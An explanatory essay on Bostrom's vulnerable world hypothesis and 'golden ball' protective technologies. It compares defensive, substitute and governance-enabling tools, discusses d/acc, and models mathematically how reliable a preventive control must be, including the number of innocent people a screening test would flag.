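# Golden balls: technologies for governing the use of dangerous inventions

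## The urn of inventions and the idea of a golden ball

A golden ball is an invention that helps to protect civilization against other, more dangerous inventions. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares the history of technology to people pulling balls from a large urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or device. Golden balls might include a cheap vaccine against an engineered virus, an instrument that lets one state check whether another has dismantled its missiles, or a licensing system for machines that make DNA to order. The vaccine protects people whatever anyone does with the virus. The instrument and the licensing system protect people by letting someone see or stop what others do, which makes them more contentious, because a government can often use the powers that stop terrorists against dissidents too.

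Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the fullest account of the urn. White balls are beneficial inventions. Grey balls do moderate harm or mix good with bad. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a later version by Bostrom and van der Merwe for general readers, describes them as inventions whose net effect is hard to estimate. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Inventions so far have been very good for people, whose numbers have grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees little sign that anyone has been careful. He does note that some societies were destroyed by other people's inventions, and that European ocean travel and weaponry came close to being a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia.

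Balls do not go back into the urn, because people can scrap a device but have no comparable way to scrap the knowledge of how to build it. Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard would then want to keep the idea quiet, but few of his colleagues would stop publishing without a reason, and giving them the reason would spread the secret. The government might close every physics department, but some of the expelled students would work out why, and scientists abroad would work it out independently. Confiscating glass and batteries would fail too, because some people would hide them. Even if civilization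 collapsed and everyone forgot the trick, their descendants would find it again once they took up nuclear physics.

The idea of a golden ball came up in conversation in April 2019, when Bostrom discussed the paper on stage in Vancouver with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, some months before it appeared in the journal *Global Policy*. TED published the session as *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019). According to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, Anderson asked whether there is a "death ball" in humanity's future. Bostrom answered that it was hard to say, that there might well be various black balls, and that there might also be "some golden balls that would help us protect against black balls". He added that he did not know in which order they would come out. A little later, Anderson suggested that ever more powerful tools must eventually let one individual take everyone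 down, and Bostrom replied that people can also invent "technologies that kind of help us control how people use those powers".

Bostrom never defined "golden ball" exactly. The term doesn't appear in the 2019 paper, which speaks of "protective technologies", and Brown's press report of the talk, *How to Protect Humanity From the Invention That Inadvertently Kills Us All*, quoted his remark without explaining it. The remark doesn't specify whether a golden ball has to work against every black ball or only one, or for how long. The paper does imply that a well-made inspection system could be a golden ball just as a scanner could, because Bostrom counts institutional designs and organizational techniques as technology.

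He was right to mention the order. A protective invention that arrives ten years after the weapon may come when nobody is left to protect, and even simultaneous arrival may not be enough. In the comments under *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected to the assumption that drawing a black ball together with its antidote leaves everyone safe. Discovering a technology is different from deploying it, and a weapon may need only one use in one place, while the protection has to work everywhere, continuously. The essay's author answered that the outcome depends on relative cost. A virus that costs $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose, and one can define an antidote as something powerful and cheap enough to win when both arrive together. That definition makes the assumption true, but it doesn't show whether any actual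 invention could be deployed widely enough to qualify.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In terms of the urn, the vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that at least one ball is black. Bostrom also gives a more careful version, which is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

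That condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. The "anarchy" thus exists within states as well as between them. Even well-run states have not managed to stop murder, and that failure would matter far more if murderers could build bombs at home.

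Bostrom counts a disaster as "devastation" if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. On stage, he loosely gave the first threshold as a billion deaths. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that 15 per cent share of the population. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the bar well short of extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would accept more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. A version of the hypothesis restricted to existential catastrophe would be a stronger claim and so less probable.

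The words "by default" matter because they mean the hypothesis could be true and civilization could still survive. When Anderson described a black ball as one that would inevitably destroy civilization, Bostrom corrected him by adding an exception for the case where we leave the semi-anarchic condition. Looking for golden balls makes sense only because of this exception, since nothing can protect against a technology that destroys its inventors whatever they do.

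Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, approves of leaving the question open and offers a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis: it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He treats the two as ends of a continuum. He also doubts that anyone could test either in the usual way, because they concern all possible future technologies. Somebody could refute the friendly version by inventing a cheap device that killed everyone, but even that would not show that the disaster had been near-inevitable. People instead have a sense of plausibility, which Nielsen thinks comes largely from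 their professional training. A physicist who knows how strange a chain reaction looks before one understands it will be more willing than an economist to believe that nature holds more such surprises.

Anderson argued, on the optimistic side, that if huge nuclear reactions were easy to set off, nature would surely have done it by now, and the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom replied that some things, like stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but practically never happen by chance. Nielsen explains more generally that random processes explore only a tiny part of an enormous space of arrangements, while a person who understands the physics can go straight to the dangerous part. So the absence of such reactions in the past is weak evidence about what a deliberate search will find, though it is also no evidence that there is anything dangerous to find.

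### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom attributes civilization's vulnerability to two gaps in government. States lack the capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping a forbidden act before someone carries it out, and the world lacks effective global governance. His four types of vulnerability depend on these gaps in different ways.

Szilard's battery and glass are the example of Type-1, "easy nukes", where a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilization with it. The less destructive a technology is, the easier it must be to use to qualify. If a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team can make a pathogen in a year that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilization to last only a few years. Civilization lacks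 the policing to prevent this. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, and the threat of punishment does not deter them. His best-known illustration of the policing needed is therefore a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a monitoring device. Global governance matters as well, because one state that declined to police its citizens could expose all the others.

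Shrinking the residual would be more attractive, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is because nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require, and the number could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Suppose that a residual of 8,000 all get the technology and are numerous enough to succeed. If the number required is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on up to 8,000, then halving the residual helps only when the number lies between 4,000 and 8,000, which happens about 8 per cent of the time.

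Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that this treats the residual as a fixed quantity. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies push people into it, and names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who suffers in the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is reasonable, but he supports it with the novel and scholarship on the nihilism of totalitarian movements, and offers no data on actual would-be destroyers. By the arithmetic above, doubling the residual would also raise the risk by only about 8 per cent. The increase could be larger if, as he suspects, even the easiest attacks need some minimum number of people working together, because additional people would matter much more near that minimum.

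A Type-2a vulnerability, "safe first strike", could lead to catastrophe even without fanatics. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because nobody could find all of their missile submarines, and many strategists think this kept the Cold War fairly stable. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unscathed, and in a crisis each side would have known that the other knew this. The weakness here is in global governance. Perfect domestic surveillance does not protect against a dangerous state, and Bostrom thinks it could make matters worse, since strong domestic control (of taxes, conscription and propaganda) made the bloodiest wars possible. He grants that surveillance technology might also help by making arms-reduction treaties easier to verify.

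In Type-2b no single actor can do much damage. The example is "worse global warming", in which the greenhouse gases from ordinary driving and heating raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees, compared with 3 to 4.5 in many projections for the real world. Each person has only a small reason to carry on, but Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half the world's population into an act that is ruinous when that many people do it. Again the main gap is in global governance, because states have to agree on limits and some will try to free-ride. Preventive policing is hardly needed, because emissions take time to build up, a government can penalize polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape punishment.

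Type-0, "surprising strangelets", differs from the other types. In this scenario, a physics experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter into strange matter, an exotic form, and destroys the planet. Analyses give this a negligible chance, but they can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists calculated that their Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Scientists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, have argued that a risk is acceptable if it is proven small or comparable to natural extinction risks. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) calls this argument naive and predicts that it would meet much stiffer resistance today. It also warns against being paralysed by every remote hypothesis.

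Strictly speaking, Type-0 exposes neither gap. Bostrom stipulates that the disaster must come from bad luck, in the sense that even perfectly coordinated actors would have judged the benefits worth the risk and gone ahead. Type-0 is the only one of his four types whose definition doesn't mention the semi-anarchic condition. Global governance becomes relevant only once somebody suspects the danger, because a cautious laboratory then achieves little by holding back if less cautious ones go ahead. Better control over what people do is therefore no direct remedy for this type, though it may help with the others.

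### How far to trust the urn

Bostrom acknowledges that the plain urn is too simple. If nobody could predict anything about a ball's colour before drawing it, there would be no point in advising people to speed up protective inventions and slow down dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. He therefore gives the balls textures that hint at their colours. He also ties some balls together with strings, so that drawing one pulls out others, and makes the urn tubular, because some inventions have to come before others. Finally, he replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors grabbing for balls.

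Ćirković thinks this is still too close to treating technology as a random process, in which people wait for a bad ball to appear and then police its use. He mentions the modified urn in a footnote, as "a mild deviation". He would rather look into the urn beforehand. He argues that engineers develop technologies in explicable steps from neighbouring ones, so it should be possible to map which technologies depend on which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and to mark the dangerous branches, much as a good car mechanic knows which parts tend to fail without having memorized the manufacturer's documentation. He presents the map more as an addition to Bostrom's proposals than as a criticism of them. He is mistaken in complaining that the phrase "technology policy" occurs only once in Bostrom's paper, since it also opens the list of policy implications.

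A partial map would be useful, and we can already identify cheaper uranium enrichment as a worrying branch. But Ćirković overstates the case for a map good enough to find black balls in advance. To show that apparently impossible projects can succeed, he cites Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars and Orville Wright's claim that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. In both cases, a well-informed person badly misjudged which technologies were possible, and making the map requires the same kind of judgement.

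The map would also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk by generating hazardous information, and Nielsen recalls an example. The weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that one way of making a crude nuclear bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out the design.

Getting people to leave a marked ball in the urn is a further problem. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that technologies and their underlying sciences are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would reliably hold back the bad ones. He thought attempts to keep military science separate from open science had succeeded for perhaps half a decade. He may have been too gloomy about narrow cases, and Bostrom favours discouraging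 a few specific lines of work. Still, even with a map showing where the dangerous balls lie, governments would have to persuade or compel everyone reaching into the urn to leave them alone.

Anderson worried instead that the urn makes the future sound settled. Bostrom replied that if people keep inventing, they will eventually pull out all the balls, but what they do with them depends on human choice. It is doubtful that they would pull out every ball. Nielsen points out that the space of possible technologies is so vast that most will never be discovered by anyone, however intelligent. A black ball might therefore stay in the urn for ever, and so might the golden ball that people were counting on.

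The most serious problem with the metaphor is that it gives each ball a fixed colour, as if an invention's danger didn't depend on the world around it. Nielsen once thought that the laws of physics and the existing stock of technology determined whether a cheap recipe for catastrophe exists, but he changed his mind. Whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters, which are an accident of history. Bostrom's wording leaves room for this, since it refers to a set of capabilities and a way of governing them rather than a single ball. "Golden" is relative too, because it describes how an invention changes the danger of another invention in a particular world at a particular time. Nielsen's example is fire, which is much easier to live with where people have fire-retardant materials, firefighting equipment, and supporting institutions and laws. Fire laws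 work only if somebody can find out who is breaking them and make them stop, whereas a fireproof wall works no matter who started the fire.

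## Which technologies protect by governing conduct

Defensive technologies, such as fireproof walls, reduce the harm of an attack or accident without controlling anyone's conduct. Governance-enabling technologies protect by letting someone observe, verify, restrict or stop what others do with a capability. An example is an instrument that helps an inspector find out who is hoarding petrol in a cellar. An electric heater is a substitute, because it keeps people warm without a fire.

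One way to tell whether a technology protects by governing conduct is to ask whether it would still work if nobody could influence the person who might do harm. A vaccine would, but a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA would not, because it protects only when the supplier turns a customer away. A substitute works only on some people. Cheap solar power may persuade a household to stop using coal, but a harmless alternative to a plague won't satisfy anyone who wants to kill billions.

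*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) sorts technologies in a related way, separating those that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it: safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, defines the three kinds in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology, as when equipment at a coal plant captures its carbon dioxide. A defensive technology reduces the risk from the dangerous technology without changing it. Sandberg's examples are seat belts and airbags, which are a little odd here because engineers build them into the car. A substitute achieves the same ends with less risk, like the chemicals that replaced ozone-damaging ones.

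Sandberg classes nuclear weapon locks and trustworthy methods for checking compliance as safety technologies, alongside carbon capture, rather than giving tools that govern conduct their own class. This is reasonable if the aim is to find where an engineer could reduce a risk, but it hides a political difference. Carbon capture reduces emissions directly, while an inspection instrument has no effect until somebody acts on its reading.

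Sandberg also lists three conditions that make a technological fix for a human problem likely to work. The technology should itself produce most of the intended effect, people should be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and the research should improve an existing standardized technical core. A vaccine can meet the first condition well, but a surveillance camera meets it badly because its effect on crime depends on guards, courts and ministers. By this test, governance-enabling tools are among the less promising fixes, and the case for them has to rest mainly on dangers that more direct fixes can't handle.

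### Closing a vulnerability and stabilizing the world

Bostrom's paper distinguishes two ways a vulnerable world can become safe. A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous capability. It closes when people can, at reasonable cost, stop the capability from causing unacceptable damage, or when civilization regresses so far that nobody can produce the weapon. Governments can instead stabilize the world by changing policing or global governance enough to keep the capability from leading to catastrophe, even though it remains as dangerous as before.

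Defensive technologies close a vulnerability, while governance-enabling technologies keep the world stable while the vulnerability remains. If cheap filters and vaccines made an engineered plague about as harmful as a bad cold, it would hardly matter who had the recipe. In the "easy nukes" scenario, a perfect monitoring system would protect cities only as long as it kept running, because people could still make bombs from batteries and glass. Defences also need upkeep, since viruses mutate and filters clog. But a household can fit its own filter, whereas monitoring has to cover the people who least want to be monitored.

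Substitute technologies can end a vulnerability without shielding or policing anyone, at least in the "worse global warming" scenario, which depends on people having an incentive to keep polluting. Sandberg notes that the price of solar modules drops by about 20 per cent each time the total volume shipped doubles. Once clean energy is cheaper than dirty energy for nearly every use, people no longer have that incentive, so by definition the vulnerability no longer exists.

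A defence can be useful even if it does not close a vulnerability. Suppose one release of a pathogen would kill 20 per cent of humanity, which is above Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for devastation. The police would then have to prevent every release. If filters and vaccines cut the toll to 2 per cent per release, it would take about eight releases to reach the threshold. Each would still be one of the worst disasters in history, but the police could miss several plots without losing civilization. If hundreds of people were determined to try, the vulnerability would remain open, but it would be considerably easier to stabilize.

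### The four steps of governing

To govern what people do with a capability, somebody has to observe the activity, recognize it as forbidden, decide what to do about it, and intervene before the harm is done. In Bostrom's imaginary High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck. Software classifies the wearer's hand movements and surroundings and flags anything suspicious. An official then reviews the feed, decides what to do, and can intervene by speaking to the wearer or sending a drone or a police unit.

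The protection is limited by its weakest step. A state with excellent cameras gets little security from them if it can't tell a home brewer from a bomb maker. Bostrom says that the feasibility of such policing depends on how long a weapon takes to deploy, how observable the preparations are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from behaviour that should stay legal. These factors determine whether the police can recognize a plot in time to stop it, but not whether an official who recognizes one will decide to act.

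A tool can supply the capacity for a step but not the will to take it. Bostrom expects that the public would support very harsh measures after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities. He warns that without such evidence of a vulnerability, the will to take robust preventive action may never appear. Even clear evidence may not be enough. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could annihilate them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom attributes this to the lack of a global authority able to enforce a treaty. On that account the failure was partly one of capacity, but the superpowers would have had to consent to such an authority.

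A government can program a machine to refuse an order or raise an alarm under a fixed rule, but automation's benefit is limited because somebody has to install the machine and leave it switched on. Even making the machine mandatory may not be enough. According to Sandberg, military resentment delayed the locks on nuclear weapons for many years after they became mandatory.

Institutions can make up for some of the missing will. If an inspectorate has a guaranteed budget, a reporting deadline and automatic sanctions, people who would rather do nothing must act to stop the process. Such arrangements count as technology in Bostrom's broad sense, so they can be golden balls too. In *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a forum post introducing their paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues also see merit in defining technology to include "institution design principles" as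 well as gadgets.

The broad definition, which counts institutions as technology, is useful because instruments and institutions often depend on each other. Sandberg points out that the ban on chemical weapons has a fairly effective enforcement organization, while the ban on biological weapons has none. A better pathogen sensor would not give inspectors the right to use it in a foreign laboratory. But institutions also depend on people being willing to staff, fund and obey them, which engineering cannot guarantee.

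### Some hard cases

Testing sewage for traces of a pathogen is mainly defensive, even though it is a form of monitoring, because it monitors the disease. Doctors can respond with vaccines and treatment without learning who started the outbreak. Bostrom likewise counts outbreak monitoring in general as predominantly protective. A government might also use the results to order a quarantine, but this would chiefly control the conduct of people who might spread the disease, rather than people who might make it. The test would become governance-enabling if investigators used it to trace a secret weapons laboratory.

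Encryption is ordinarily defensive, because it protects a message without controlling the people who want to read it. It also makes governance harder for others. Bostrom thinks the spread of encryption and anonymization tools leaves the future of state monitoring less clear online than in the physical world, although his Panopticon would avoid this problem because its cameras would record whatever people typed. But if a laboratory encrypted a dangerous genetic sequence and gave the key only to researchers it had vetted, encryption would restrict what others could do. Encryption is therefore governance-enabling when the holder of the key uses it to control access to a dangerous capability, and otherwise it tends to weaken governance.

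A spy satellite supplies observation and, with good analysts, recognition. It is governance-enabling only when it helps enforce a limit, as when one state uses the pictures to check that another is keeping to an arms agreement and is prepared to respond if it isn't. The same pictures can also help with targeting, which may make the world more vulnerable. Bostrom cites work suggesting that advances in remote sensing, together with drones, AI and better delivery systems, threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. He also quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period in the Cold War when American forces could identify Soviet submarines by hull number, in port or at sea. Seeing a rival's weapons that well brings the world closer to the "safe first strike" scenario.

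A lock on a weapon is easier to classify. It is governance-enabling because it restricts what the person holding the weapon can do, even though it observes nothing. Whoever controls the code decides beforehand, and the lock intervenes by default.

An ankle tag is also governance-enabling, and Bostrom describes the device in his Panopticon as its successor. The tag observes the wearer's location, a simple rule recognizes a breach, and officials decide and intervene. The tag is weak at recognition because a location signal can show that somebody has left home after curfew, but not that somebody at home is growing a pathogen. Fear of getting caught may still deter an ordinary offender, but it would not deter the apocalyptic residual.

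### Speeding up protection

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones, especially those that raise or reduce existential risk from nature or from other technologies. The principle makes sense even if people will eventually develop everything they can, because the order in which technologies arrive still matters. His examples of what to speed up are better monitoring of disease outbreaks, which is mostly defensive, and better detection of secret programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, which is governance-enabling. He evidently means the principle to favour both kinds of technology.

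Applying the principle requires telling protective inventions from dangerous ones in advance, which people have done badly. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet officials told Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers later used a translation in designing a stealth bomber. Some cases are easier, because the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Anyone who knew how much more energy nuclear reactions release than chemical ones could foresee that nuclear bombs would be more destructive. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the journal version of the 2022 paper, concludes that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing, which seems about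 right.

Slowing a technology down is also a way of governing conduct. Sandberg looked at past attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found that bans can work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, or have strong incentives to get it. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, quotes a similar warning from Sandbrink and colleagues that delay may be difficult unless one actor, or a few coordinating ones, leads the field.

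Speeding up a protective technology is easier than limiting a dangerous one, because it doesn't need everyone's agreement. If nine funders reject a good vaccine project, the tenth can still pay for it. Sandberg also expects new funding to meet less resistance than new limits. For governance-enabling tools, this advantage applies only to research. One foundation can pay for a better radiation detector, but it cannot make a government allow its use.

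### Defence first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants technology to advance faster, with more of the effort going into technologies that improve people's ability to defend themselves than into those that improve their ability to do harm. He calls this programme d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). It resembles Bostrom's principle, but the "decentralized and democratic" part makes it a rival to his remedies. Buterin prefers defensive technology to centralized control, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks*. He worries about who would run an authority that can watch everyone, which Bostrom is willing to consider.

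Buterin has recently put the point more strongly. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reported in November 2026 that Buterin considers it hopeless to try to slow AI, and that he fears AI safety will amount to the supremacy of a few unless somebody offers an alternative model. The fear is reasonable, because a monitoring system may do a lot of damage in the hands of a bad government, while a filter does little. Defence also has the practical advantage that people can start building it without permission. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, reported that his original essay had inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for new companies.

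Still, d/acc has sometimes included control. Coinlive, summarizing the 2025 essay, reports that Buterin proposed legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and a mechanism for a global "soft pause" through industrial-scale hardware. Both would govern conduct, and the pause would need something close to global coordination. The pause is hard to reconcile with his more recent view that a brake is hopeless, unless he means that an emergency stop could work where a general slowdown could not.

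Some d/acc tools would also make governing harder. 林田's *イーサリアム創設者ブテリン氏、仮想通貨とAIの統合論を公表* summarizes another essay, in which Buterin recommended AI models that run on the user's own machine and cryptographic payments that conceal who is buying an AI service. These tools protect customers from companies and governments, but they would also prevent a supplier from noticing that one customer keeps asking about pathogens. This is a drawback of d/acc for anyone who thinks some capabilities will need monitoring, though privacy is a large part of what Buterin wants from these tools.

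Defensive tools can also help control people. The LessWrong forum post *beyond defensive technology* argues that these tools protect the status quo, whatever it is. In its example, a dictator uses AI models to spy on people's internet use. Research that makes models harder to trick is clearly defensive, but here it would stop dissidents from evading the spying. Similarly, good bunkers might make a government more willing to start a war. The post still describes most defensive tools as beneficial, but its argument shows that Buterin cannot guarantee a tool will spread power simply by choosing a defensive one.

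Markets undersupply safety because it is largely a public good, and Nielsen observes that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to align the market with differential development. As one remedy, he considers taxing technologies that harm third parties, perhaps including an "AI danger tax". But a tax collector has to measure the harm, identify who caused it and make them pay, so defence might depend on governance for its funding. *reply to vitalik on d acc*, another LessWrong post, adds that d/acc relies on its followers to build only approved kinds of technology and to praise others for doing the same. This culture would have to outlive everyone who now believes in it. Religions have managed that, but the post suggests that incentives often shape culture, and a company that could make more money from a dangerous product would need some other reason not to make it.

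Bostrom would reply that some destructive capabilities may have no adequate defence, or none that any society could afford. He thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons, in which case "easy nukes" would leave the world permanently vulnerable unless civilization regressed. He admits that differential development, such as speeding up research on defences, offers no solution on its own if protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or if destruction keeps the advantage even once technology is fully mature.

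Buterin could answer that nobody knows which future weapons will have no defence, and that a control system built for those weapons could also be used in all other cases. This is a good reason to try defence first against threats such as airborne disease, where filters and vaccines are plausible and nobody has to trust a central authority to use them well. It helps much less with a weapon that no filter or vaccine can stop. If anyone could destroy a city with a battery and some glass, people would have to rely on somebody noticing and stopping every attempt.

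## How reliable and how early a control must be

How close a control has to come to stopping every attempt depends on how many attempts people make. Suppose that N people are able to use a dangerous technology, and that each has a chance p of trying to cause a catastrophe in any given year. That gives N × p attempts a year on average. Suppose also that a control stops a fraction q of the attempts, that attempts are independent of each other, and that one success is enough for a catastrophe. The risk over T years is then:

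risk = 1 − exp(−N × p × (1 − q) × T)

The quantity N × p × (1 − q) × T is the average number of successful attacks in the period. If that average is x, the chance of no successful attacks is exp(−x). All the inputs in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real values.

If a million people could misuse a dangerous invention and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, there will be about 100 attempts in a century. A control that stops 99 per cent of them lets one through on average, which leaves a 63 per cent risk of at least one success. To reduce that risk to 1 per cent, the control has to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts. If only 10,000 people could misuse the invention and each is just as unlikely to try, there will be about one attempt in a century, and stopping 99 per cent is enough to keep the risk to 1 per cent.

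| Attempts stopped | Risk over a century, 10,000 capable people | 100,000 capable people | 1,000,000 capable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The effects of restricting access and intercepting attempts multiply. A government that can't build a control that is 99.99 per cent effective can get the same result by combining a licensing system that keeps out 99 of every 100 capable people with a police force that stops 99 of every 100 attempts by the rest. Even a weak control gives people time to look for better protection. With a million capable people, stopping 90 per cent of attempts barely changes the risk over a century, but it lengthens the average wait for a disaster from one year to ten.

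The multiplication works only if plotters are as rare among licence holders as among everyone else. Somebody who wants to destroy civilization may be willing to train for years to get a licence. If half of the would-be attackers get licences, the number of attempts falls only by half, and the 99 per cent police force leaves a risk of 39 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The two measures also fail together if one corrupt official can both issue licences and warn plotters about the police. Some technologies can't be licensed at all, because, as Bostrom points out, restricting materials does not help when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass, metal and batteries of "easy nukes".

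The results are very sensitive to p. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but this guess does not cover how many of them act in a year. Suppose the figure is exactly one in a million and each of these people makes a single attempt in 40 years. A million capable people then produce one attempt every 40 years, and a control that stops 99 per cent of attempts leaves a risk of 2.5 per cent over a century. If the technology is so simple that all eight billion people can use it, the same assumptions give 200 attempts a year. To keep the century's risk to 1 per cent, the control could then miss no more than one attempt in two million.

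When the inputs are this uncertain, modest improvements reduce risk less than one might expect. Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent relies on uncertainty about how many attackers a black ball would require. Uncertainty about the number of successful attacks has a similar effect. Suppose the average number per century could lie anywhere from 0.01 to 100, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance of at least one successful attack in a century is then 56 per cent. Halving the number of attackers, or the share of attempts that the control misses, lowers it only to 49 per cent, because in most of the possible cases the world was already fairly safe or is still almost certain to be hit. A hundredfold cut lowers it to 9 per cent. Tools that protect against an unknown black ball therefore have to reduce successful attacks by a factor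 of ten or a hundred to lower the risk much.

### Where the model misleads

Attempts are unlikely to be independent. Bostrom expects that once somebody had destroyed a city, doing so would become a more familiar and therefore more tempting option. The control's failures may also cluster, perhaps because of a war or a coup. Suppose it stops 99.99 per cent of attempts for 99 years but none for one year. With an average of one attempt a year, the risk over the century rises from 1 per cent to 64 per cent. A breakdown of one month raises it to about 9 per cent, or more if plotters have been waiting for a breakdown. Spare equipment, loyal staff and funding that continues after elections are therefore at least as important as a better sensor.

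The assumption that one successful attack is enough to devastate civilization fits a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. It is too pessimistic for "easy nukes", where devastation might take hundreds of successful attackers, and for cases where defences are good. In the earlier example, filters and vaccines hold the toll of each release to 2 per cent of humanity, so devastation takes about eight releases. With one attempt a year, a control that stops 97 per cent of attempts leaves only about a 1.2 per cent chance of eight or more successes in a century. Stopping 97 per cent is far easier than stopping 99.99 per cent, but three releases would still succeed on average, each killing some 160 million people.

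q and N will also change over time. Suppose that 10,000 people can use a technology today and that cheaper equipment doubles the number every five years. If the control keeps stopping 99 per cent of attempts, the risk is about 4 per cent over the first 30 years but 52 per cent over 50 years. To keep the yearly risk from rising, the control would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts within about 33 years. Bostrom thinks a new technology could remain so hard to use for several years that only specialists, such as people in one type of laboratory, can misuse it. Screening applicants for those jobs could meaningfully reduce the risk during that period, which would also be the time to prepare for wider access.

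A good control may also reduce the number of attempts, because people who expect to be caught often don't try. Deterrence would help against extortionists, who hope to live and spend the money, but it would do little against members of the residual. A planner who counts on deterrence may therefore overestimate the protection against the people who matter most.

### The innocent people a test would flag

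Plotters are so rare that even an accurate test will mostly flag innocent people. If one person in a million is a plotter, there are 8,000 among the world's eight billion people. A test that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would find 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter it finds.

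Bostrom predicts that after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, there would probably be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. People who had never seen such an attack would presumably accept much less. With the test above, the authorities would lock up ten times as many innocent people per plotter as in Bostrom's prediction. To bring the ratio down to a hundred to one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent, and the authorities would still lock up nearly 800,000 innocent people.

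A second check can greatly reduce the number of innocent people flagged. If reviewers clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and 1 per cent of the plotters, about 80,000 innocent people remain flagged, or ten for each plotter. But the number of plotters who escape rises from 80 to about 160. Reviewers could miss fewer plotters by keeping every doubtful case flagged, but they would then falsely accuse more people. A low rate for one kind of error does not show that the system works, because a government needs both rates to be low.

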